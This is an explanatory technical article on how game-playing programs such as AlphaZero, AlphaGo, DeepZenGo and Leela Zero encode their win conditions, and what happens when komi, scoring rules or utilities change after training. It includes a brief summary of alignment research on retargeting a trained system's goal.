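# Retraining game-playing value networks for altered rules and win conditions

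## How a self-play program learns the goal of its game

A self-play program learns a game by playing against itself and adjusting to the results. The best-known one is AlphaZero, which the London laboratory DeepMind presented in December 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games to learn from. Starting from random moves, it reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours.

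A self-play program contains a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that change during training. One part of it, the value network, estimates from a position how the game will end. The value network learns the win condition from the results of millions of finished games, which the program's code determines under one set of rules. Programmers don't write the win condition into the network, so it is stored in the weights, mixed in with everything else the network has learned.

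Go associations have revised the number of points White gets for moving second, and chess players try variants with different pawn moves. What a trained network can still do after such a rule change depends on which part of the program encodes the goal.

### Winning at Go and at chess

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, Black first, and try to surround more of the board than the opponent. A group of stones with no empty point next to it is captured and removed. When both players pass, they count the score. Under area scoring, which Chinese rules use, a player gets one point for every intersection that the player's stones occupy or surround. Under territory scoring, which Japanese rules use, a player gets one point for each surrounded empty intersection and one for each captured stone. The two methods usually agree on the winner, but they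 reward slightly different play at the end: an unnecessary stone inside one's own territory loses a point under territory scoring but doesn't change the score under area scoring. AlphaZero used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a strict form of area scoring that treats every stone on the board as alive, so that a computer can count without judging which stones are dead.

Moving first in Go is worth several points, so White receives compensation called komi, typically 6.5 points in Japan and Korea and 7.5 in China. The half point prevents ties. If Black finishes with 184 points of area and White with 177, Black wins by half a point when komi is 6.5 but loses by half a point when it is 7.5. The size of komi is a convention, and the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association, raised it from 5.5 to 6.5 in 2002 because Black had been winning 51.855 percent of games.

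Players of unequal strength often play a handicap game, in which the stronger side starts at a disadvantage. In Go the weaker player takes Black and puts two or more stones on the board before White's first move, and komi usually drops to half a point. In chess the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece, which chess players call giving odds.

A player wins a chess game by checkmate. The game is a draw if the player to move is not in check but has no legal move (stalemate), or if enough moves pass without a capture or pawn move. AlphaZero's code scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It uses the same values in Go. Unlike chess, Go is decided by points, but the code ignores the margin, so a win by half a point and a win by fifty both score +1.

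### The training loop

For any position $s$, AlphaZero's network returns two things, which Silver and colleagues write as

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ comes from the policy network, the part that gives each legal move a probability of being worth searching. The number $v$ comes from the value network. It lies between −1 and +1 and estimates the result for the player whose turn it is.

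Before choosing a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search grows a tree of moves one simulation at a time and averages the evaluations below each move. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

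Selection starts at the current position, the root of the tree, and walks down it. At each position the search takes the move $a$ with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, $P$ is the move's probability from the policy network, and $N$ counts visits. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) uses 1.1 for the Go program KataGo. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the rules. In MuZero, $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows logarithmically, increasing by only 0.04 after 800 visits.

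Suppose a position has 100 visits and $c = 1.1$. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 60 visits and an average value of 0.20. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 5 visits and an average value of 0.15. The formula gives A a total of 0.31 and B a total of 0.33, so the next simulation goes through B, although A has the higher average so far. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so whether B gets more visits soon depends on its average alone.

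When the walk leaves the tree, the search adds the new position as a leaf and the network evaluates it. That value $v$ then travels back up the path. Its sign flips at every turn, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other, and each move on the path updates its average:

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N \cdot Q + v}{N+1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N+1$$

The value of the root is the plain mean of all the leaf evaluations, each taken from the root player's side. Older chess programs instead use minimax, which gives a position the value of the line in which both sides play their best moves. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, whereas minimax passes the biggest error up to the root.

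After 800 simulations the program looks at how often each root move got a visit, turns these counts into a probability distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and draws its move from that. It plays both sides like this until the game is over. Only then does the code apply the scoring rule and produce the result $z$. Every position of the game now becomes a training example, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

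$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the result of the game. For a position the network valued at +0.3, this term is 1.69 if the player to move went on to lose and 0.49 if that player won. The second term pulls the policy towards the visit counts of the search, and the third keeps the weights small (its $c$ is a different constant from the one above). The improved network then plays the next games. The cycle helps only as long as the search improves on the network's initial output. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's initial policy yield many positions but little new information about moves.

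Learning a win condition from game results is slow. Wu notes that value training gets only one noisy binary result per game, shared by all its positions. AlphaZero played about 21 million training games of Go and 44 million of chess, and anything its value network learned about winning came from the results of those games.

### Two places for one goal

A finished AlphaZero program stores its goal in two places. The first is the scoring code, which produced the game results used in training. The program still uses this code during play, because some simulations reach the end of a game. At these terminal positions, the search uses a constant −1, 0 or +1 instead of the network's estimate, as *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) explains.

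The second place is the weights of the value network, which encode a version of the win condition called the absorbed goal. Every evaluation of an unfinished game depends on it. An engineer can quickly rewrite the scoring code, but the weights have no corresponding line to edit. The input to AlphaZero's Go network doesn't include komi either. It consists of 17 planes, or grids of numbers, of which 16 show each player's stones in the eight most recent positions and one shows the colour to move. A network trained at one komi therefore keeps estimating the chances of winning at that komi, even after the scoring code changes.

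AlphaZero's method is general, but each set of trained weights is specific to one game under one set of rules. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of its three games, starting from random weights each time. *Learning to Play* (2026), another textbook, rightly calls it surprising that one architecture can play such different games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's search stops at terminal positions and uses the simulator's result, whereas MuZero's search gives these positions no special treatment and always uses the network's value. MuZero uses its scoring code only during training, so changing that code afterwards does not affect its search.

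The policy network carries the goal too, as habits of play. It has learned to imitate searches that served the old win condition, and these habits go a long way on their own. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, worked with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open project that follows AlphaZero's method. Its policy learned from the visit counts of a search, and it plays at about master strength from a single evaluation, with no search at all. (They chose the word "master" with care, since such ratings come from online blitz games and matches between programs.)

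A policy learned under the old rules can keep the search from trying a move that the new rules have made good. Suppose the move was pointless under the old rules, so the policy gives it a probability of 0.001, and suppose the search counts an unvisited move as an even game, $Q = 0$. After 800 simulations, with $c = 1.1$, the move's total in the selection formula is only 0.03. The search never tries it as long as some other move has a higher total. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* describes a version that counts every unvisited move as a loss, which makes the total even lower.

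Further training doesn't necessarily bring such moves back quickly. When Miłosz and colleagues trained their network for about two thousand more steps under unchanged rules, it solved new puzzles mainly where it had already ranked the winning move second or third. It solved no new puzzles where the old policy had given that move a probability below about 0.05. They trained without search and deliberately kept the policy close to the original, so the threshold may well differ in full self-play, where programs add random noise to the move probabilities at the root of the search to force exploration.

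### Eight leaves out of 800

How much can the scoring code achieve alone, with the weights left as they are? Take a middlegame search with 800 leaf evaluations, of which 8 reach the end of the game. All 8 are losses for the player at the root. The network evaluates the other 792 leaves, at +0.10 on average. The root value is

$$\frac{792 \times 0.10 - 8}{800} = 0.089$$

Now rewrite the scoring rule so that all 8 losses count as wins, and hold the visits fixed. The root value becomes

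$$\frac{792 \times 0.10 + 8}{800} = 0.109$$

The goal has turned into its opposite wherever the search could see the end of the game, and the root value has moved by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to +1. In general, flipping $k$ results out of $n$ evaluations moves the root by $2k/n$. In the opening $k$ is normally zero. (Go has an odd exception, since two passes in a row end the game at any point, but a trained policy gives an early pass next to no probability.)

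Holding the visits fixed understates the effect somewhat. Suppose all 8 endings lie behind one root move with 20 visits, and the network values that move's other 12 leaves at −0.5 on average. The move's average value is −0.70 under the old rule and +0.10 under the new one. The selection formula will now send more simulations to that move, and these may find more endings that count as wins. A search can therefore find a new kind of win if one is within reach, but because it averages its results, it needs many visits before the win noticeably changes the value at the root.

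Near the end of the game, most evaluations come from finished games instead of the network. If 600 of the 800 evaluations are finished games, all losses under the old rule, and the network values the remaining 200 at +0.10, the root value is −0.725. When the new rule counts those losses as wins, the root value becomes +0.775. One move before the end, when every legal move finishes the game, the average includes no network estimates.

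If the scoring code changes but the value network is not retrained, the program should play for the new goal when its search can reach the end of the game, and for the old goal before that. Suppose a chess program trained with stalemate as a draw now runs with code that counts it as a win for the side that forces it. A few moves from a stalemate, the search will find it and the program will play for it. Thirty moves earlier, the program may have to decide whether to trade pieces into an ending where stalemate is the most it can force. The value network still rates that ending as a draw, so the program has no reason to make the trade and may never reach a position where the new scoring affects its search.

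### Retargeting the search

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, care about this division because a system whose planning survived a change of goal would be far easier to correct. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposed to "retarget the search" by finding the general-purpose search process inside a trained AI and pointing it at the AI's internal concept of what people want. This assumes that training produces both the search process and the concept, and critics disputed the first. One commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose search would work for any goal but whose heuristics and endgame tables are only for winning. A Stockfish that had to maximise its number of pawns would need new ones. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah also expected training to embed heuristics specific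 to the goal. Wentworth answered that many heuristics depend on the environment instead, as straight-line distance does in a maze, whatever the destination. The experiments since then are small. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found planning inside a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with paths that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up from June 2025, examined a five-million-weight agent for a Minecraft-like game and found no long-range planning that one could redirect. Copying in only 500 to 50,000 weights from versions trained further on other rewards did make the agent pursue those rewards, but this looked more like strengthening particular reflexes than giving a planner a new goal. Wentworth still proposes retargeting the search in *The Plan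 − 2025 Update* (2025), which identifies the theory of how minds form natural concepts as the main bottleneck. A commenter there doubted that concepts such as love or humour would come naturally to an AI at all. AlphaZero is a much easier case in one respect, since its search is ordinary code that anyone with the program can read. But the Stockfish objection still applies, because the search relies on a value network that has learned one goal.

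### Three kinds of alteration

A change to a game can affect which moves are legal, how a finished game is scored, or how unequal the players are, and these changes affect different parts of the program.

Adding new legal moves to the code that generates the search tree lets the search follow them at once. The network's output may already include them. AlphaZero's chess policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, including moves of one to seven squares in any of eight directions from any square, so it has an output for a pawn stepping sideways. But the program set the probability of every illegal move to zero throughout training, so that output is not yet meaningful. The value estimates are also inaccurate, since they come from games in which no pawn could move sideways.

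A new scoring rule changes the results of games but leaves the tree of possible games the same. The simplest example is a change to komi, the points White receives in Go for moving second, which changes the winner only in games decided by less than the change. This can still be a large change for a value network, because many games between strong players are that close.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) includes both kinds of change. Of its nine chess variants, eight change the legal moves, for instance by forbidding castling or letting pawns move backwards, and one changes a result by making stalemate a win. The two kinds overlap slightly, because the two variants with backward and sideways pawn moves also needed a change to the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without progress. Those pawn moves don't reset the count, because otherwise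 games might never have ended.

Games between unequal players differ from self-play even when the rules stay the same. In self-play, both sides use the same network and the same amount of search, so $v$ estimates the result between equals. A strong player who gives odds starts from a position that would be lost between equals and counts on the opponent's mistakes. The training results don't show how likely those mistakes are. Go handicaps also change the scoring, since the extra black stones come with a komi of half a point instead of the usual 6.5 or 7.5.

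## From adjustable scoring to a fixed komi in Go programs, 2006 to 2018

Before value networks, a Go program stored its goal only in its scoring code. It searched a tree of moves, much as AlphaZero later did, but evaluated each new position with a rollout, a fast, partly random game played from that position to the end. It then counted the board and recorded a win or a loss. Programmers began combining rollouts with tree search in 2006. Over the next nine years, the best programs rose from below 6 kyu, the level of a middling club player, to about 6 dan, the level of a very strong amateur, according to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017).

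The program used komi only at the end of a rollout, when it subtracted komi from Black's lead. Suppose 100 rollouts from some position end with Black ahead by 9 points or more in 46 games, by exactly 7 in 8 games, and by 5 or less (or behind) in the other 46. At a komi of 7.5, Black's win rate is 46 percent. If the operator changes the komi to 6.5, the win rate rises to 54 percent, because the eight games with a 7-point lead are now wins. The program needs no retraining, and its next search uses the new komi.

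### Slack play in lopsided games

These programs maximised the chance of winning and ignored the margin, so they played badly when far ahead or far behind. Althofer (2008), in *On the Laziness of Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search in Non-tight Situations*, isolated the effect in a game simple enough that the right move is clear. Each player has one stone in its own lane and moves it one or two squares per turn, and the first to reach the end wins. Black has six squares to cover, so opening with a single step is always a mistake. Althofer's program tried each move in random games and chose the one that won most often.

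With 32 random games per move, Black mistakenly opened with the single step in only 64 of 10,000 games when White had five squares to cover, which makes the race close. When White had ten squares to cover and Black could hardly lose, Black made this mistake in 4,687 games, almost as often as if it had chosen by coin toss. The program also played worse when it was losing, making the mistake in 642 games when White had three squares to cover.

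This happens because nearly all rollouts in a lopsided game have the same result, whichever move the program plays first. Suppose the final scores of a Go position's rollouts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and one move is worth 2 points more than another. In an even game, the better move wins 54 percent of its rollouts and the worse one 50 percent. When the program is 50 points ahead, both win more than 99 percent, and the gap between them is about 0.15 percentage points. After 1,000 rollouts of each move, the worse one has at least as many wins about 4 percent of the time in the even game and about 37 percent in the lopsided one.

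The weakness was embarrassing in handicap games, which start out lopsided, because exhibition games against professionals usually involved a handicap. Baudiš (2011) describes the problem in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, a thesis about the Go program Pachi. A strong human who gives a handicap plays patiently and waits for mistakes, but a program in that position chose the moves that its rollouts misjudged most, which were often easy to refute. With a large lead, the program made moves that did little to protect its stones and got into unnecessary, complicated fights.

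### Setting a false komi

Go players had long suggested a remedy called dynamic komi, in which the program uses a false komi in its own search to make a lopsided game look close, so that the rollouts can separate good moves from bad ones. The game is still scored with the real komi. Baudiš reports that programmers were sceptical because the method deliberately puts wrong results into the search tree. The simplest version in Pachi started with a false komi of 7 points against Black per handicap stone and reduced it evenly to zero by about move 200. In a six-stone game, the false komi began at 42 points and fell to 21 by move 100.

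Two more flexible methods react to the position on the board. The score-based method, in the form that Wu and colleagues give, sets the new komi to

$$k' = k + \alpha\,E[\text{score}]$$

where $k$ is the real komi and $E[\text{score}]$ is Black's average margin in the rollouts after komi. If $k$ is 7.5 and Black leads by 20 points on average, $\alpha = 1$ gives a komi of 27.5 and makes the game look exactly even. The factor $\alpha$ shrinks as the game goes on, because a program that still plays for a false komi in the endgame may miss the real win. With the settings that Wu and colleagues chose, it is 0.97 at the start, 0.5 around move 162 and 0.13 by move 250.

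The win-rate method adjusts the komi according to the program's win rate rather than the score. The program raises the komi against itself by one point if its win rate is above a chosen interval and lowers it by one point if the win rate is below, repeating this until the win rate is inside the interval. Baudiš got the best results with an interval of 45 to 50 percent, which keeps the program slightly behind under the adjusted komi. Althofer's program had also played best when the race was balanced or slightly unfavourable.

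Near the end of a game, a single point of komi can turn a sure win into a sure loss, which would make the komi set by the win-rate method jump back and forth. Pachi therefore stored the lowest komi at which a lead had turned into a deficit, and kept the komi against itself below that value from then on. Komi in its own favour was capped at 30 points, and in the last 5 percent of the game none was allowed, so that the program could detect a lost game and resign.

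Pachi with the win-rate method won 54.2 percent of even games against Pachi without dynamic komi at 3.6 minutes per game, and 59.4 percent at 20 minutes. With the score-based method, it won 46 percent. The win-rate method also helped in handicap games, whether Pachi gave or received the stones.

Baudiš also changed the komi several times within one search, so the tree averaged results from rollouts scored under different komi. Pachi still played better than when it kept one komi for the whole move. He concluded that search trees tolerate shifts in the evaluation well. A rollout program's goal could thus be changed in the middle of a search.

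### AlphaGo's fixed half

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, added a value network to the rollouts. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give the evaluation of a leaf $s_L$ as

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda z_L$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the value network's estimate, $z_L$ is the result of one rollout from that leaf, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. This equal mixture won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only the network or only rollouts. The network judged positions more accurately than the fast rollouts did, but the rollouts ended in positions that the code could score exactly.

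DeepMind trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, with komi fixed at 7.5. Half of every evaluation now came from a network that had learned to predict wins at that komi. In the earlier position with 100 rollouts, the rollouts gave Black a 46 percent chance of winning at 7.5. If the network gives the same estimate and the operator changes komi to 6.5, the rollouts' estimate rises to 54 percent while the network's stays at 46, so the program's combined estimate is 50 percent.

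A network with a fixed komi also limits dynamic komi. Wu and colleagues tested the score-based method in their program, CGI, in games where it gave an older version four handicap stones. CGI won 22 percent of these games with a network that had a separate output for each komi, and 10.4 percent with an ordinary network, where only the rollouts could follow the false komi. Part of that gap must come from the ordinary network being weaker in general, since it also lost most even games against the other network.

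An engineer could train a new network for every komi, but this took weeks. On four graphics cards, Wu and colleagues needed about three weeks to generate 30 million self-play games and another two to train a value network on them. They also worried that networks for different komi would differ in strength. Programmers usually avoided the extra training and reused networks trained at a komi of 7.5 for games played at 6.5.

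The scoring rules were fixed along with the komi. In the forum post *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, KataGo's author, lightvector, explains that the major projects all trained under area scoring because it lets a program play on until it has captured every dead stone without changing the result. The code can then settle the status of each group automatically.

### How often the wrong komi changes the winner

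A network trained at a komi of 7.5 misjudges the winner of a 6.5-komi game only if Black wins by exactly half a point. Wu and colleagues found that such games made up 0.78 percent of the 6.5-komi games on KGS, an online Go server. (Another passage of their paper gives 0.68 percent, or 2,630 games.) In handicap games with a komi of 0.5, the winner changes if Black wins by 0.5 to 6.5 points, and 5.33 percent of the games fell in that range. These low shares made it seem safe to use the network at other komi values without retraining it.

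The final results of games between humans understate the problem, though, because one point of komi can change the win rate a good deal in the middle of a close game. In one position that Wu and colleagues published, their multi-output network gave Black a 42.4 percent chance of winning at a komi of 6.5 and 34.0 percent at 7.5. On the empty board, it gave Black 63 percent at 0.5 and roughly 50 percent at 7.5.

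Slack play also makes half-point results more likely. A program that scores a 10-point win and a half-point win the same will often let its lead shrink to half a point, where the wrong komi can change the winner. Althofer had run experiments on simple games in which each side had its own winning condition, so that both could win at once. The programs often reached a result that both counted as a win. In Go, the equivalent would be for Black to assume a komi of 5.5 and White a komi of 7.5.

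Over roughly the first 150 moves of the 0.5-komi games on KGS, an ordinary network trained at 7.5 komi predicted the winner better than the output trained for 0.5. Black was usually the weaker player and won only 39.88 percent of these games, but both estimates assumed equally strong players. The 7.5 network underestimated how much the low komi helped Black, which happened to offset its overestimate of Black's skill. Later in the game, when the score mattered more than the players' strength, the output for 0.5 was more accurate.

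### DeepZenGo against Mi Yuting

In March 2017 the program DeepZenGo, by Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato, played three leading professionals from Korea, China and Japan under Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5. According to the results in *World Go Championship 2017*, it lost its first game, playing White against Mi Yuting of China, by resignation after 283 moves. Morawiecki (2017), in the computer-go mailing list thread *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, reported that in the endgame the program estimated its chance of winning at 84 percent when it was already clearly 2 or 3 points behind.

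Kato answered within hours that DeepZenGo's value network had learned under Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5, so errors were to be expected in close games. The team had known this but had put off correcting it because it thought such games were too rare and the correction too difficult. Wu and colleagues later cited the game as a case where the wrong komi mattered in practice.

The komi mismatch would have made DeepZenGo overrate its position, since it had White and its network gave White one point too many. But the mismatch doesn't fully explain the error. If Black was ahead by 2.5 points, an extra point of komi would have left Black ahead by 1.5. Area and territory scoring seldom differ by more than one point, so White would still have been losing. Either the network also misjudged the position, or the mismatch had hurt White earlier, when the program mistook a narrow loss for a win and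 gave up points it needed.

To fix this, Kato lowered the komi in the rollouts to 5.5 and left the network at 7.5, so that the average would behave like 6.5. DeepZenGo played with this setting the next day and lost to Park Junghwan of Korea. It again gave away points in the endgame, but Kato traced these moves to a different problem, misreading which groups were alive. The day after that, it beat Iyama Yuta of Japan. Kato thought the new komi had worked, but two games are hardly enough to establish that.

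On the mailing list, programmers discussed how to fix the network itself. David Ongaro proposed training it with komi as an input, so that one network could handle many values. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who started the program Leela Zero later that year, replied that training only meant leaving a program to run for two to four weeks, and that the hard part was getting games at other komi. A researcher at Paris 8 University asked why they couldn't rescore the existing games with a different komi, since the policy network that played them ignored komi anyway. Pascutto saw two obstacles. The games would have to continue to a position that a program can score without mistakes, and a player who is half a point behind should choose different moves from one who is half a point ahead. Detlef Schmicker had already added six komi inputs to the network of his program Oakfoam and trained it on human games,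 but he hadn't really tested whether they helped.

### Why 5.5 and 7.5 don't average to 6.5

Kato's remedy would be exact if the win rate fell by the same amount with each point of komi, and if it did so equally for rollouts and network. Under area scoring the win rate falls in steps. When every intersection belongs to one player or the other, the two totals add up to 361, so the difference between them is odd. (Exceptions come from shared empty points that neither player can safely fill, and Wu and colleagues found an even difference in only 1.5 percent of their self-play games.) A komi of 5.5 and one of 6.5 therefore nearly always give the same winner. Wu and colleagues' network had learned these steps, as its estimates for the position mentioned earlier show:

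| Komi | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's win rate | 51.2% | 51.1% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 34.0% | 33.9% |

The correct value at 6.5 komi is 42.4 percent. If the rollouts followed the same curve, averaging their value at 5.5 with the network's value at 7.5 would give 38.2 percent. Leaving the rollouts at 6.5 would give the same average, so lowering them to 5.5 makes no difference here. Lowering them to 4.5 would bring the average to 42.6 percent, within 0.2 percentage points of the correct value.

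The championship used territory scoring, under which even score differences are common. If DeepZenGo's rollouts counted territory, the change from 6.5 to 5.5 did affect them, but it created a new problem near the end of the game. If the score is settled and the network and rollouts are both accurate for their own komi, a 7-point lead for Black before komi counts as a win in the rollouts at 5.5 and a loss in the network at 7.5, so the average is 50 percent. A 6-point lead also gives 50 percent, although at the true komi of 6.5 Black wins with a lead of 7 and loses with a lead of 6. Rollouts at 6.5 would have given averages of 50 percent for the 7-point lead and zero for the 6-point lead. The change to 5.5 makes the estimate less biased overall, but the estimate no longer distinguishes a half-point win from a half-point loss.

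Rollouts also respond less to komi than a value network does, as Wu and colleagues found on the empty board. For example, if one point of komi moves the network's estimate by 4 percentage points and the rollouts' by 1, then in a game with a komi of 6.5, the network at 7.5 rates Black 4 percentage points too low and the rollouts at 5.5 rate Black 1 percentage point too high. Their average is still 1.5 percentage points too low.

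In the endgame, rollouts scored at the true komi already corrected much of the error from using a value output for the wrong komi. Wu and colleagues took the 2,630 KGS games that Black had won by half a point at a komi of 6.5 and went back ten positions from the end. Two versions of their program, one using the network's output for 6.5 and the other its output for 7.5, played out each position twice, with colours reversed. The version with the correct komi won only 51.52 percent of the games. They point out that when Black can secure a 7-point lead, the 7.5 output rates all of Black's moves close to zero, including the best ones, so the choice between them depends on the rollouts. They add that many of the human players had probably made mistakes in the last ten moves, so fewer of these positions depended on half a point than the game records suggest.

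### AlphaGo Zero without rollouts

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained entirely by self-play and lacked this safeguard. It ran no rollouts and evaluated each new position once, with its network. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero, introduced two months later, worked the same way.

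The scoring code had supplied half of every evaluation in AlphaGo, but the search now used it only for positions where the game had ended. There were no longer any rollouts, so an operator who wanted to play at a komi of 6.5 could not set the rollout komi to 5.5 or any other value. Dynamic komi in its old form was also impossible.

In Wu and colleagues' endgame, Black can secure a 7-point lead, which wins by half a point at a komi of 6.5. A network trained at 7.5 rates all of Black's moves as losing, so small errors in its estimates decide which one Black plays. White is actually losing, but the network rates White as almost certain to win, which gives White equally little reason to prefer one move over another. Both sides therefore play slackly when a single point decides the game, until the search gets close enough to the end to score finished games.

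### Leela Zero's colour inputs

Volunteers trained Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, on their own computers at a komi of 7.5. Its network was not designed to take komi as an input, but it received two grids that showed whose turn it was. One was filled with ones when Black was to move and the other when White was, and the unused grid contained zeros. The remaining grids described the stones as the mover's or the opponent's, without naming colours. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an Alignment Forum post about Leela Zero, polytope observed that the two turn grids could equally indicate komi. Komi always added 7.5 points to White's score, so the grid for Black's turn also indicated that the mover's opponent received 7.5 points.

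This means that Leela Zero had trained at two values of komi after all, seen from the mover's side: +7.5 and −7.5. Values between 0 and 1 in the grids might then stand for komi in between. If the grids contain $b$ and $w$, the simplest reading is that the mover pays

$$7.5\,(b - w)$$

points. With both grids at 0.5, komi is zero. For Black to pay 6.5, $b$ would be about 0.93 and $w$ about 0.07. The network's first layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so halfway inputs produce halfway sums there. Later layers are not linear, and Leela Zero never saw such values in training, so its final estimate could turn out to be anything.

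Leela Zero's evaluations at other komi were often reasonable. A GitHub user, alreadydone, published a version of the program that supported them. In a 2018 forum thread, *Experimental LeelaZero*, Uberdude used it with zero komi to analyze a famous game that the Japanese master Shusaku played in 1846, before komi existed. The network estimated Black's chance of winning at 60 percent at the start. It rated one of Shusaku's early moves a mistake, as human commentators had, and rated his most celebrated move about 5 percentage points below its own choice. The 60 percent is plausible, but it may be too low for such a strong program. Wu and colleagues' much weaker network gave Black 63 percent at a komi of 0.5, and stronger players should turn the first-move advantage into a win more reliably.

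Reports about handicap games were mixed. One member wrote that the program had just beaten a top professional who had a four-stone handicap, but Uberdude looked for the game and couldn't find it. Another member posted a game by an account that he understood to use the same version, in which it played moves he would have expected from a 10-kyu player. Nobody in the thread established whether the altered inputs had caused the weak moves or whether the program was so far behind that it evaluated all moves as equally lost.

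As polytope remembered it, smaller Leela Zero networks tended to give sensible results for values between the two they had trained on, but some of the later, larger ones gave nonsense. He guessed that a larger network has more freedom in how it fits those two values, so its behavior between them is less constrained. In *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), Morandin, Amato, Pascutto and colleagues proposed training networks of this kind to predict the win rate at every komi instead.

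## Predicting several outcomes instead of one win rate, 1992 to 2020

An engineer can't easily adjust a value network trained at one komi, because its output is a single number that already combines how likely each result is with how much it counts. The alternative is to train the network to predict only how likely each result is, and to let ordinary code decide what each result is worth. If $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability that a game from position $s$ ends with result $x$, and the utility $u(x)$ is the worth of that result, the value of the position is

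$$U(s)=\sum_x u(x)\,p(x\mid s)$$

The utilities are a few numbers in the code, so an engineer can change them after training and leave the weights alone.

AlphaZero's value network for chess estimates the same sum with the utilities fixed at +1, 0 and −1, so its output is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A position that is sure to be drawn and a position that each side wins half the time both have a value of 0. If draws counted as wins for Black, White would lose every game from the first position but still win half the games from the second. Distinguishing the two positions would require separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss instead of AlphaZero's single value.

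The method is limited because the probabilities come from games between players who pursued the old goal. Suppose White wins 30 percent of the training games from some position, draws 50 percent and loses 20 percent. If draws now count as Black wins, the sum gives White a 30 percent chance. But a White player who has to win will avoid exchanges that lead to a draw, and will win and lose more games than before. A Black player who only needs a draw will look for those exchanges. White's real chance could be above or below 30 percent. The sum is right only for players who keep playing as if a draw were still worth half a win.

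Search corrects part of this error. Every leaf now has a value under the new utilities, including the many leaves where the game hasn't ended, so search can choose moves for both sides inside the tree according to the new goal. But the outcome probabilities at those unfinished leaves are still based on the old way of playing from there on, and the policy network still gives higher probabilities to moves that were good under the old rule.

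The general theory of this method in reinforcement learning goes by the name of successor features. For a fixed way of acting $\pi$, a system learns to predict how much of each of several features its future will contain. The predictions form a vector $\boldsymbol{\psi}$, a goal is a vector $\mathbf{w}$ of weights on the features, and the value of an action is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

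In a board game, the features are the possible results and the weights are their utilities. Changing $\mathbf{w}$ immediately gives new values, but they assume the system keeps following its old policy. A system can do better by storing predictions for several policies and always choosing the action with the highest value under any of them. If the predictions are exact and the environment stays the same, this does at least as well as the best stored policy. In a two-player game, the opponent's goal changes too, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

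### Gammons in backgammon

Backgammon players roll dice to race their checkers around a board. The winner earns one point, two for a gammon (a win before the opponent has taken any checker off the board), or three for a rare third kind of win. The first player to reach an agreed number of points wins the match, so the value of a gammon depends on the score. For example, a player who needs only one point gains nothing extra from a gammon.

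Gerald Tesauro of IBM began training backgammon networks by self-play in the early 1990s. His *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes the simplest version, which had one output, White's chance of winning. His later program, TD-Gammon, had four outputs, which estimated the chances of a plain win and a gammon for each side (*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, 1995). He left out three-point wins because they hardly ever happen. The program calculated the expected points after each legal move and chose the move with the highest total.

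Suppose a player can choose between a safe move and a bold one, and the network predicts these results:

| | Plain win | Gammon win | Plain loss | Gammon loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 50% | 10% | 35% | 5% |
| Bold move | 36% | 20% | 34% | 10% |

If every point counts the same, the safe move is worth 0.25 points on average and the bold move 0.22. Now suppose the player needs two points to win the match and the opponent needs one. A gammon wins the match, a plain win leaves both players one point short with equal chances, and any loss ends the match. The safe move wins the match 35 percent of the time and the bold move 38 percent, so the bold move is better, although the network's predictions are the same. A program can store a table of the chances of winning the match from each score and use it to set the utilities. The free program GNU Backgammon does this, and its networks also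 predict three-point wins.

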